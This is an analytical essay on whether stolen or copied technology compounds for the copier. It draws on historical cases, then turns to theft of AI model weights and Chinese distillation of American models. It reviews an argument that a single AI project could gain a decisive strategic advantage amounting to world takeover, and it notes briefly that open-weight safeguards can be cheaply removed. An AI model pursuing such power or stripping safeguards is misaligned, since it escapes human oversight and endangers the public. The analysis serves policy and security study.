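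In industries where Chinese espionage had succeeded, American exports fell by 40% over ten years. Chinese exports of the same kinds of products fell at first and later recovered, with no sign of a gain large enough to offset the American loss. Chinese exports rose in industries where the espionage had failed. If they would have risen similarly in the other industries without the theft, successful theft left Chinese exports lower than they would otherwise have been.

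Stealing technology is unlikely to have hurt Chinese exporters that much. The comparison rests on only 26 failed attempts, and a third of the product categories in the failed group also appear in the successful group. Kao and Tadepalli also warn that export data don't capture any benefit to companies that use stolen technology to replace imports at home. SMIC sells nine-tenths of its output in China, so much of its growth would not show up in export data.

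The evidence about victims is better, but a victim's loss doesn't reliably show how much the thief gained. Kao and Tadepalli found that within five years of a successful theft, victims' revenue fell by about 40% relative to other companies in their industry, while failed attempts were followed by no such fall. The damage was greatest in industries that spend relatively little on research, perhaps because stolen technology stays useful for longer there. Searle and Vivian (2021), in *Surprisingly Small*, found a much weaker effect on the share prices of companies named as victims in American criminal cases, although investors may not see the full damage when the news comes out.

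AMSC's quarterly revenue dropped from more than $100 million to $9 million after the theft, mainly because Sinovel, its largest customer, stopped honouring its contracts. Sinovel did not gain as much revenue as AMSC lost. Some thieves also gain without acquiring any technology. Kao and Tadepalli describe a Chinese irrigation company that used an American rival's confidential pricing plans to undercut it.

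The closest study of companies that gained from stolen trade secrets is about patents instead. *A Trojan Horse Inside the Gates* examined more than 3,000 lawsuits over American drug patents between 1998 and 2015, and found that the accused companies invented more afterwards than similar companies did. It attributes this to what they learned from information the patent owner had to reveal during the case. But patent owners may prefer to sue companies whose research is already going well, and an accused company has not necessarily copied anything.

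## What separates the cases that compounded from those that did not

Samsung went from licensing a memory chip to leading the market in nine years, while Soviet computer makers copied IBM for longer and fell further behind. A third view is that copying has no usual result and the outcome depends on who copies and what they copy.

Cohen and Levinthal argue in their theory of absorptive capacity that a company copying others must do its own research to use their knowledge. They cite a study of people learning to program, nearly all of whom wrote new programs by adapting examples. The better these learners understood why the examples worked, the better they did.

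They also looked for signs of this in data on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers in the 1970s. When rivals can easily pick up a company's findings, the company has less reason to pay for research that only produces inventions. But easy leaks are a reason to do more research if it also helps the company use its rivals' findings. In chemicals and electrical equipment, two of the four industries they could examine separately, companies spent more on research relative to sales where findings leaked more easily. They did not consider this a direct test, and the data don't measure how well companies copied. But the result suggests that copying can encourage a company's own research instead of replacing it.

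Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, argues that when an invention is easy to imitate, the profit may go to whoever owns the complementary assets needed to sell it, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. The British company EMI introduced its CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional X-ray images of the body, in the United States in 1973. According to Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, hospitals needed more training and servicing than EMI could provide. General Electric and another American company, Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment, and they could work out the scanner's essential features from the machine itself. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead, and the next year another company had to rescue it.

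Teece's theory is about profit, and a copier can profit for years without inventing anything. The theory helps to explain which copiers can afford research, but not which of them will do it.

### Seven factors

The two theories and the cases suggest seven things that might decide whether a copy compounds:

- whether information was what the copier mainly lacked
- whether know-how came with the copy
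- whether the copier had the absorptive capacity to use it
- whether it could finish copying before the frontier moved on
- whether its own designers kept designing
- whether demanding buyers or strong rivals tested the result
- whether materials, parts and further copies stayed available

In the table, "yes" is the answer that should favour compounding, and a question mark means the evidence is too thin to score. The scores are judgements, and several are debatable. The last column gives what happened afterwards, whether or not the copying caused it. The table leaves out most of the companies accused of stealing trade secrets, because little is known about what their engineers did with the secrets.

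| Case | Lacked information | Know-how came too | Could absorb it | Faster than frontier | Kept designing | Demanding buyers or rivals | Supplies continued | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machines in the US | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own inventions after about 40 years |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Head start, invention little changed |
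| Soviet copy of the Nene jet engine | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Own designs within about ten years |
| Soviet IBM clones | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Dependence |
| East German espionage | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes | Gains that faded |
| German patents in the US | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | More invention |
| Chinese steel plants with training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Gains that grew for 40 years |
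| Chinese steel plants without training | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Gains that faded |
| Soviet propeller mills | No | Partly | Partly | No | ? | Partly | Partly | Continued reliance on foreign tools |
| Chinese fighter engines | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own engines, two decades behind |
| Samsung memory chips | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took the lead |
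| RCA's chip process in Taiwan | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Took the lead after 40 years |
| Proton cars in Malaysia | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | Partly | No | Yes | Dependence |
| Indian medicines | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Compounded in manufacturing |
| Sinovel's turbine software | No | Partly | Partly | ? | ? | Partly | No | Decline |
| SMIC's chip processes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Growth, about five years behind |
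| German technology in the US after 1945 | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Partly | Little civilian gain |

Whether a copier lacked information seems to affect how much it gains from a copy at first, but not whether the gain lasts. Indian chemists could read a drug's structure in its patent but had needed permission to make it. Their manufacturing skill still compounded.

### Documents without people

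The last case in the table is the largest test of what documents can do by themselves. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain and France sent investigators through German factories and laboratories to collect technology for their own industries. The American programme screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions to turn into reports for sale, according to the historian Douglas O'Reagan. British officials who processed the documents thought that perhaps 5% of a typical batch had any real value to industry (O'Reagan 2014, *Science, Technology, and Know-How*).

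The British tried hard to write useful reports. They put competing companies on the same team so that each would notice if another left something out, and the head of the American effort said he envied the results. But the Board of Trade, the ministry in charge, concluded that the reports were "quite insufficient" for a new user to set up and run a German process, especially if that user did little research of its own. O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* describes how the textile company Courtaulds asked to go back to a German plant it had already inspected, because only the technicians there could tell it what it needed to know to build its own plant.

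From July 1946, Britain moved towards longer visits by individual companies. The companies had a selfish reason to want this, because reports, unlike private visits, also helped their rivals. But officials who disliked favouring particular companies came to accept that reports mostly helped the companies that had sent investigators.

American companies were disappointed partly because they had less to learn than they expected. One investigator expected German high-pressure hydraulics to be far ahead but found the equipment had a much lower safety margin than American equipment. A machine-tool journal complained that fewer than one report in ten contained anything useful to American industry. O'Reagan found exceptions, such as parts of the chemical industry and magnetic tape recording. He thinks France probably gained the most, because it helped rebuild German science in its zone and built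 lasting ties with German researchers.

O'Reagan suggests that governments today should worry less about leaked data drives and more about building scientific relationships abroad. American disappointment with the copied papers is weak support for this, because a country already at the frontier gains little from even a complete copy. A country further behind might find the same papers more useful. The Soviet Union bought every British report, at an estimated cost of more than $400,000 a year.

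The Chinese steel plants give better evidence that know-how matters, because the trained and untrained plants had similar machines and worked under the same government. But Proton also had a willing teacher, Mitsubishi, and stayed dependent. Soviet engineers copied the Nene without help from Rolls-Royce and were soon designing their own engines. Teachers probably matter most to a copier that starts with few skills, as the steel plants did, but they can't make a company use what it has learned.

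### Skills and secrecy

East German industry had trained engineers and its own patents, yet its gains from spying faded, so absorptive capacity is not enough to make gains compound. The Chinese steel plants started with little absorptive capacity, and those with Soviet teachers acquired it over time.

Secrecy can also keep a skilled copier from using its skills, because a thief often can't show the documents to all its engineers, as a company with a licence can. Cohen and Levinthal describe gatekeepers, who follow outside work and explain it to their colleagues. They argue that a few gatekeepers are not enough unless the whole group knows the subject well. Relying on them works especially badly when a field is changing fast and nobody can predict who will need a given piece of information. Igor Kurchatov was an extreme gatekeeper, because he passed on the spies' results without saying where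 they came from. One of his physicists worked with a badly wrong figure for a fusion fuel while the right one was in the secret files.

Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a company can simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring, since new employees need time to learn how the company works. Samsung seems to have bought quite a lot of it by opening a subsidiary in Silicon Valley, but its Korean staff already knew a lot about production, so the engineers it hired had capable colleagues to work with.

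### The speed of the frontier

Samsung and the Soviet clone makers both copied in fast-moving fields, so the frontier's speed can't explain why only Samsung caught up. The copier's speed relative to the leader's does distinguish the two cases, but it nearly restates the result, because a copier that finishes each generation faster than the leader is catching up by definition. It is still useful as an early sign, since the Korean lag in memory chips halved between the first chip and the second, eight years before Samsung took the lead.

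The skills a copier needs may matter more than how fast the field moves. Teece argues that before an industry settles on a standard design, an imitator can change the product and may end up with the version that becomes standard. Afterwards, companies compete mainly on price, and large-scale production becomes much more important. He gives the IBM System/360 as an example of a settled design. Soviet planners therefore copied it when success depended heavily on mass production, which their computer factories did badly. Success in memory chips also depended on good production, which was what Samsung did best.

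### Designers and customers

Of the seven factors, continued design work best matches the outcomes in the table. The copiers that made lasting gains all kept designing, and none of those that became dependent, declined or lost their gains clearly did. But this is partly true by definition, since a copier can't invent more if its designers have stopped. Design work can also be partly a result of the transfer. The trained steel plants, for example, set up laboratories because their Soviet teachers encouraged it.

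A copier will probably become dependent if it stops doing its own design work, but it may fail even if it continues. The Soviet Union kept designing its own supercomputers, and they fell behind by about as many years as its cloned computers did. India has worked on its own fighter engine since the 1980s and still buys American engines.

Demanding buyers and strong rivals explain the difference almost as well. Hyundai and Proton both learned from Mitsubishi, but only Hyundai had to sell abroad, and it became an inventor. The trained steel plants are the main exception, because they pulled further ahead of the untrained plants for years in a planned economy where plants rarely suffered for making poor products. Even there, the gap widened about twice as fast after China began to open to foreign trade. Competition also doesn't always reward quality. Sinovel had dozens of Chinese rivals, but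 they competed mostly on price and quantity, and many made poor turbines.

### When the supplies stop

For some products, a copier that has the design still needs a supplier. Teece explains that a company that licenses a petrochemical process also needs the right catalyst, a substance that speeds up the reaction. The catalyst's most important properties depend on its physical structure, and a chemist who analyses it can't tell how the maker produced that structure. If the supplier stops deliveries, the plant may have to close. Copiers face much the same problem with turbine blades.

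A steady supply of foreign technology helped Samsung, which could buy the best machines and concentrate on making chips. But Proton could always get more help from abroad and used it to put off designing an engine. When Soviet help to the Chinese steel plants stopped in 1960, the plants with trained workers developed their own version of a new process, while the Chinese chipmaker Jinhua never recovered from losing American equipment in 2018. The steelworkers already knew how to run and improve what they had, whereas Jinhua had barely started, so continued supplies seem to matter most in the early years.

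### How far to trust the comparison

The table has 17 cases, too few to cover the 128 possible combinations of seven yes-or-no factors. Many of the factors also occur together. Samsung had teachers, skilled staff, foreign customers and access to equipment, so its success doesn't show which of them were necessary. Most of the cases are also famous, and anyone who scores them already knows how they ended, which makes it easy to assume that a successful copier must have had good engineers.

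Closely matched pairs are more informative than the table as a whole. The steel plants are evidence that training mattered, and the two carmakers are evidence that pressure from customers did, although Malaysia also had fewer engineers than South Korea. The best pair for judging continued design work is the Soviet hydrogen bomb and the Soviet clones. The Soviet government kept an alternative to the American design for the bomb but mostly gave up its alternatives when it turned to clones.

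Soviet institutions may have caused much of the harm that seems to come from copying. Of the six cases in the table that ended in dependence, decline or fading gains, four come from planned economies. Soviet computer factories, for instance, had weak incentives and too few good chips, whatever design they built.

The Soviet successes are consistent with this. The atomic bomb project had Stalin's personal attention and hundreds of thousands of workers, and a handful of working bombs was enough to change the military balance. A useful computer industry needed thousands of reliable machines, along with programs, spare parts and people to repair them. The government could overcome the economy's weaknesses for one project, but not for every office and factory that needed a computer.

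## How far the historical factors apply to a stolen research AI

A thief would need much less know-how to use stolen AI weights than a copier needs to build a jet engine from drawings. American businesses, from start-ups to some of the largest, run AI models that Chinese laboratories built, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Few of these businesses could have trained such a model themselves. The models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the weights and anyone with the right hardware can run them. Users can also alter them, and removing a model's safeguards takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

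However, developers of open-weight models prepare them for outsiders to use. A laboratory may run its unreleased model on software written for its own chips, and a thief who took only the weights would have to write replacement software. Good engineers could probably do this in weeks or months. That delay would be trivial when copying a fighter jet, but it matters more when the state of the art advances within months.

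### A copy that brings its own skills

The Chinese steel plants that kept gaining on the others had received both Soviet machines and Soviet teachers. A stolen research AI could serve as both. It could write software that the thief's engineers don't know how to write, and explain why a training run failed. It could therefore supply much of the know-how and absorptive capacity that earlier copiers had to bring or build themselves.

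How much a stolen AI gives the thief depends on which parts of research it can do. Experienced researchers have a sense of which problems are worth working on. They usually learn this by working beside senior people, and a spy can hardly write it down. If the AI has this judgement, the thief gets the judgement by copying the file. If the AI only carries out experiments that people choose, a weak laboratory will use it to run many poorly chosen experiments quickly.

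Secrecy should also limit the use of a stolen model less than it limited the use of stolen papers. Igor Kurchatov could not show most of his physicists the papers that would have helped them. A thief could let hundreds of engineers use a stolen model without telling them where it came from, although some would probably guess from its answers.

In the historical cases, continued design work matched the outcomes better than any other factor, and the thief's managers would still have to decide to build a successor. They might be tempted to stop designing their own models, because they could offer customers a better product at once by using their chips to run the stolen model instead of training a new one, much as Soviet planners gained a library of software by cloning IBM's computers. But they would also need fewer engineers to design a successor if the AI did most of the work.

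A thief that hides the model has no outside customers to judge it, and the historical copiers that lacked demanding customers mostly did badly. The lack of customers may matter less for research, because the thief can give the stolen model and its own new model the same tests and see which does better. A Soviet computer factory that met its output target, by contrast, might never learn how its machines performed.

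### Chips in place of uranium

Stealing an AI's weights would not reduce the thief's need for chips, just as stealing bomb drawings did not reduce the Soviet Union's need for uranium. Chips last for years, while a bomb uses up its plutonium or uranium. But the Soviet Union could look for more ore, whereas a country that can't buy chips has to learn to make them. Even SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, is about five years behind TSMC.

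Chips may matter more once AI does the thinking. Suppose a research project takes the leader 100 days, of which 60 go on thinking and programming and 40 on waiting for experiments to run. A rival with half as many chips needs 60 days plus 80, so it works at 71% of the leader's speed. Now suppose both get the same AI, which does the thinking and programming ten times as fast. The leader's project takes 46 days and the rival's takes 86. The rival is faster than before, but it now works at only 53% of the leader's speed. (The numbers are invented.)

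The leader might not get the full benefit of this advantage, because it needs many of its chips to serve paying customers, while a thief could use nearly all of its chips for research.

Stolen methods could also let a country do more with a small supply of chips. The stolen implosion design helped the Soviet Union stretch its uranium supply by letting it use poorer ore. An algorithm that trains an equally good model with half the computing would weaken chip controls in a similar way. A government that relies on these controls therefore has an extra reason to protect its laboratories' methods.

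### How quickly a stolen model ages

If the leader's capability doubles every four months, a thief who can't build a successor to the stolen model has half the leader's capability after four months, a quarter after eight, and an eighth after a year. A computer maker whose own machines don't improve takes six years to fall that far behind a rival that doubles performance every two years.

Most thieves would also do some research and copy what they could from the leader's products and publications. In the catch-up model, doubling every four months means the frontier grows at 208% a year, with continuous compounding. If the thief's own research adds 20% a year and imitation closes the gap at a rate of 104% a year, the thief settles at 36% of the frontier before the theft. That puts it six months behind, and the theft immediately brings it level.

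If the thief's research doesn't speed up after the theft, the thief loses half of that gain in under three months. The table shows where the thief ends up if the stolen AI speeds up that research by different amounts.

| Thief's own research after the theft | Share of the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| No faster than before | 36% | 6 months |
| Half the leader's pace | 50% | 4 months |
| Three-quarters of the leader's pace | 67% | just over 2 months |
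| Same as the leader's pace | 100% | none |

A thief that reaches half the leader's pace has multiplied its own rate of invention by five, so the theft has compounded. But its lasting gain is only two months, because the victim runs the same AI on more chips. Two months still matters at this speed because it means 40% more capability at any given time.

Even this result assumes that the thief keeps replacing the stolen model with better ones. The leader's researchers will soon be using newer models, so a thief that still relies on the stolen one will probably not sustain half the leader's pace for long.

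### What people have argued from history

A thief could replace an ageing stolen model by stealing the next one, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that spying would not keep up with research. He imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and expected only slightly more leaks and successful spying than today, because people, companies and governments would still work at human speed. For example, if a spy took six months to get a file out while research went ten times as fast, the delay would equal five years of ordinary progress.

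As evidence, Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. This is a poor example of slow spying, because the Soviets got the design early and much of the delay came from obtaining uranium and making plutonium. A thief with enough chips could use stolen weights without a similar delay.

Britain's failure to keep its textile machines at home is possible evidence against his claim, but he replied that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. This is reasonable, since a laboratory can guard one building and a few thousand employees more easily than Britain could guard every port and mechanic. He said he wasn't particularly confident in the claim, because AI might make spying either easier or harder.

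The claim was part of an argument about whether one AI project could gain the power to take over the world. Kokotajlo thought that a country 30 years ahead of all others could have done so at several points in the last 300 years. If progress went 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months to three years should be enough. He thought a project could build such a lead by keeping its discoveries secret, and put the chance that some project would gain this power at 30% or more.

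*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* later withdrew the argument because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds ten ideas a year, the rival needs three years to reach where the leader is now. If the rival starts finding 100 ideas a year, it needs less than four months.

He compared the two projects to identical cars speeding up on a ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for published discoveries, which every project can use.

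His correction doesn't affect the claim about spying, but it changes how much a thief needs to steal. As long as laboratories publish a lot, a follower's lag in months will shrink as research speeds up, even without theft. If the leading laboratories stop publishing, theft becomes more important to the follower. In the discussion of his review, Kokotajlo said that slow spying would help the leader, but that he didn't know whether it would help enough to make up for its shrinking lead.

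The claim about spying is also based on human copiers working at human speed. A follower with a good AI of its own could use it to look for weaknesses in the leader's security or to work out how a new product was made. But once AI does most of the leader's research, fewer people will know anything worth selling to a spy.

A nuclear spy could describe implosion in a report, but AI may have few secrets like that. If AI progress comes mainly from training larger models on more data with more chips, stealing the training methods doesn't supply the data or the chips. Spies should then matter less than they would if progress came from new ideas.

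This reasoning applies to stolen ideas but not to stolen weights. Weights are what the leader gets for all its spending on chips and data, so the more scale matters, the more a thief saves by taking them. Stealing weights is closer to stealing the plutonium for a bomb than to stealing the bomb's design. But scale also makes the successor model more expensive, and the thief has to pay for that itself. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman cite figures from the research group Epoch AI suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic alone spent $18 billion on computing for research and development between 2024 and early 2026.

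### Thefts of weights so far

Few thefts of model weights have become public, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. In autumn 2026 the congressman Ro Khanna asked five American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about any attempts by China or others to steal their weights. He warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. In the catch-up model the lead does vanish at once, but it comes back unless the thief can then do research as fast as the leader.

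Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two break-ins in October 2026. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that Fireworks confirmed unauthorised access to incomplete model weights belonging to some customers. Accounts differ on which break-in gave that access. *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (UNN, 2026) links the partly built models to the first, while *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) links the AI data to the second.

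Fireworks' investigators blamed the first break-in on a criminal group seeking money. A common crime of this kind is reselling access to AI models that someone else pays for. Thieves like these have no laboratory that could turn a stolen model into a better one. Incomplete weights from a hosting company also fall far short of a leading laboratory's best research model.

Other thefts may have gone unnoticed, since copying a file leaves the original where it was. A government that stole a research AI would also have good reason to keep the theft secret, because a victim that learned of it could improve its security before the next attempt.

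### Chinese distillation of American models

The closest thing to large-scale theft of AI research is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Distillation can be legitimate, as when a company makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own model, but the big American laboratories forbid rivals to copy their models this way.

According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have been distilling U.S. models since at least late 2024: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from models such as Claude and GPT, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

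The companies allegedly gained access to Claude through resellers and fake accounts. Wildeford and Bearman report that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to explain the reasoning behind an answer. A model trained on such explanations can learn the steps as well as the result.

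Distillation is better than most ways of copying a finished product, because the copier can keep asking questions. The British company Courtaulds had to ask for a second visit to a German plant, but a distiller can query the source model millions of times without revealing who is learning from it.

Nobody has shown publicly how much the Chinese companies gained. The agencies report "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) says they also dispute DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because that figure leaves out the true cost of the data it took from American models. But Wildeford and Bearman, who want the United States to punish the companies, concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". Another model's answers can clash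 with the copier's own training data and may not improve the copier's model at all. One reader complained that the rest of Wildeford and Bearman's article treats distillation as an easy way to transfer a model's abilities.

Billions of tokens is also very little compared with the trillions that developers use to train a leading model. But a worked solution to a hard problem may teach a model far more than the same amount of ordinary text, so the effect wasn't necessarily small.

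China's lag seems short. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that in September 2026 an American AI developer tested the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI. The developer found that the model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee concludes that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But five months is not much less than six, and the test covered only one skill. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Moonshot says its best open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trails the top American models.

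A short, steady lag doesn't show whether the copying has compounded. Help Net Security reported that Z.AI had distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, so Chinese companies were still drawing on recent American models more than a year after the first campaigns. Dependence would explain this, but a company that invents quickly would also copy when copying saved it work.

Wildeford and Bearman think the gains from distillation compound. A company that copies a model's programming ability can use it to write software and prepare data for its next model, so it starts that model from a better position. They also say that Chinese companies make real advances of their own, but that distillation makes the companies look more independent than they are. If they are right, both sides may misjudge what China could do without American models.

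Distillation requires access to the supplier's model, so the supplier can cut the copier off. American companies can also secretly send a suspected copier to a weaker model or give it altered answers. But a thief who has the weights needs nothing more from the victim to keep running the model.

Banerjee pointed out that downloadable models make stolen weights less valuable, unless the stolen model can speed up AI research. If a government can download a model five months behind the best one, it initially gains at most five months by stealing the best one.

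### The objection that no earlier technology did research

The strongest reason to distrust these comparisons is that no machine in the historical record could improve itself. A propeller mill could not design a better mill, and the Soviet engineers who cloned the IBM System/360 had to do all the thinking themselves. If a stolen AI can do the thinking, copiers may no longer fail in the usual ways, and the seventeen historical cases, in which people did the research, may be of little use for predicting what happens.

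Skilled people who changed sides, such as Samuel Slater, are a partial precedent for a stolen research AI, and transfers of this kind were among the most successful in the historical record. The precedent is only partial because whoever stole the AI could run thousands of copies of it, which was impossible with a skilled worker.

The usual reply is that the thief's other inputs would still limit it. In the earlier example, the rival with half the leader's chips spent 80 days of each project waiting for experiments. Even an AI that did all the thinking instantly would only cut the rival's projects from 140 days to 80, making the rival 1.75 times as fast. The same AI would cut the leader's projects from 100 days to 40, making the leader 2.5 times as fast.

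The strength of this reply depends on how much of AI research consists of waiting for chips. Anthropic says "We build Claude with Claude", and Wildeford and Bearman report that OpenAI has said the same of ChatGPT. But the share of the work that AI does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI writes 80% of a laboratory's code, and writing code takes a fifth of its researchers' time, AI saves them at most 16% of their time. Progress can also speed up because a laboratory buys more chips, so faster progress is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research well.

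The AI might also find ways to learn more from each experiment, which would make chips less of a limit. Suppose the leader's 100-day project needed only 10 days of experiments, and the rival's therefore 20. With an AI that thinks and programs ten times as fast, the rival's project would take 29 days instead of 110. Its research would go almost four times as fast, a much larger gain than in the first example. But the rival would still fall from 91% of the leader's speed to 66%, because the leader would need only 19 days.
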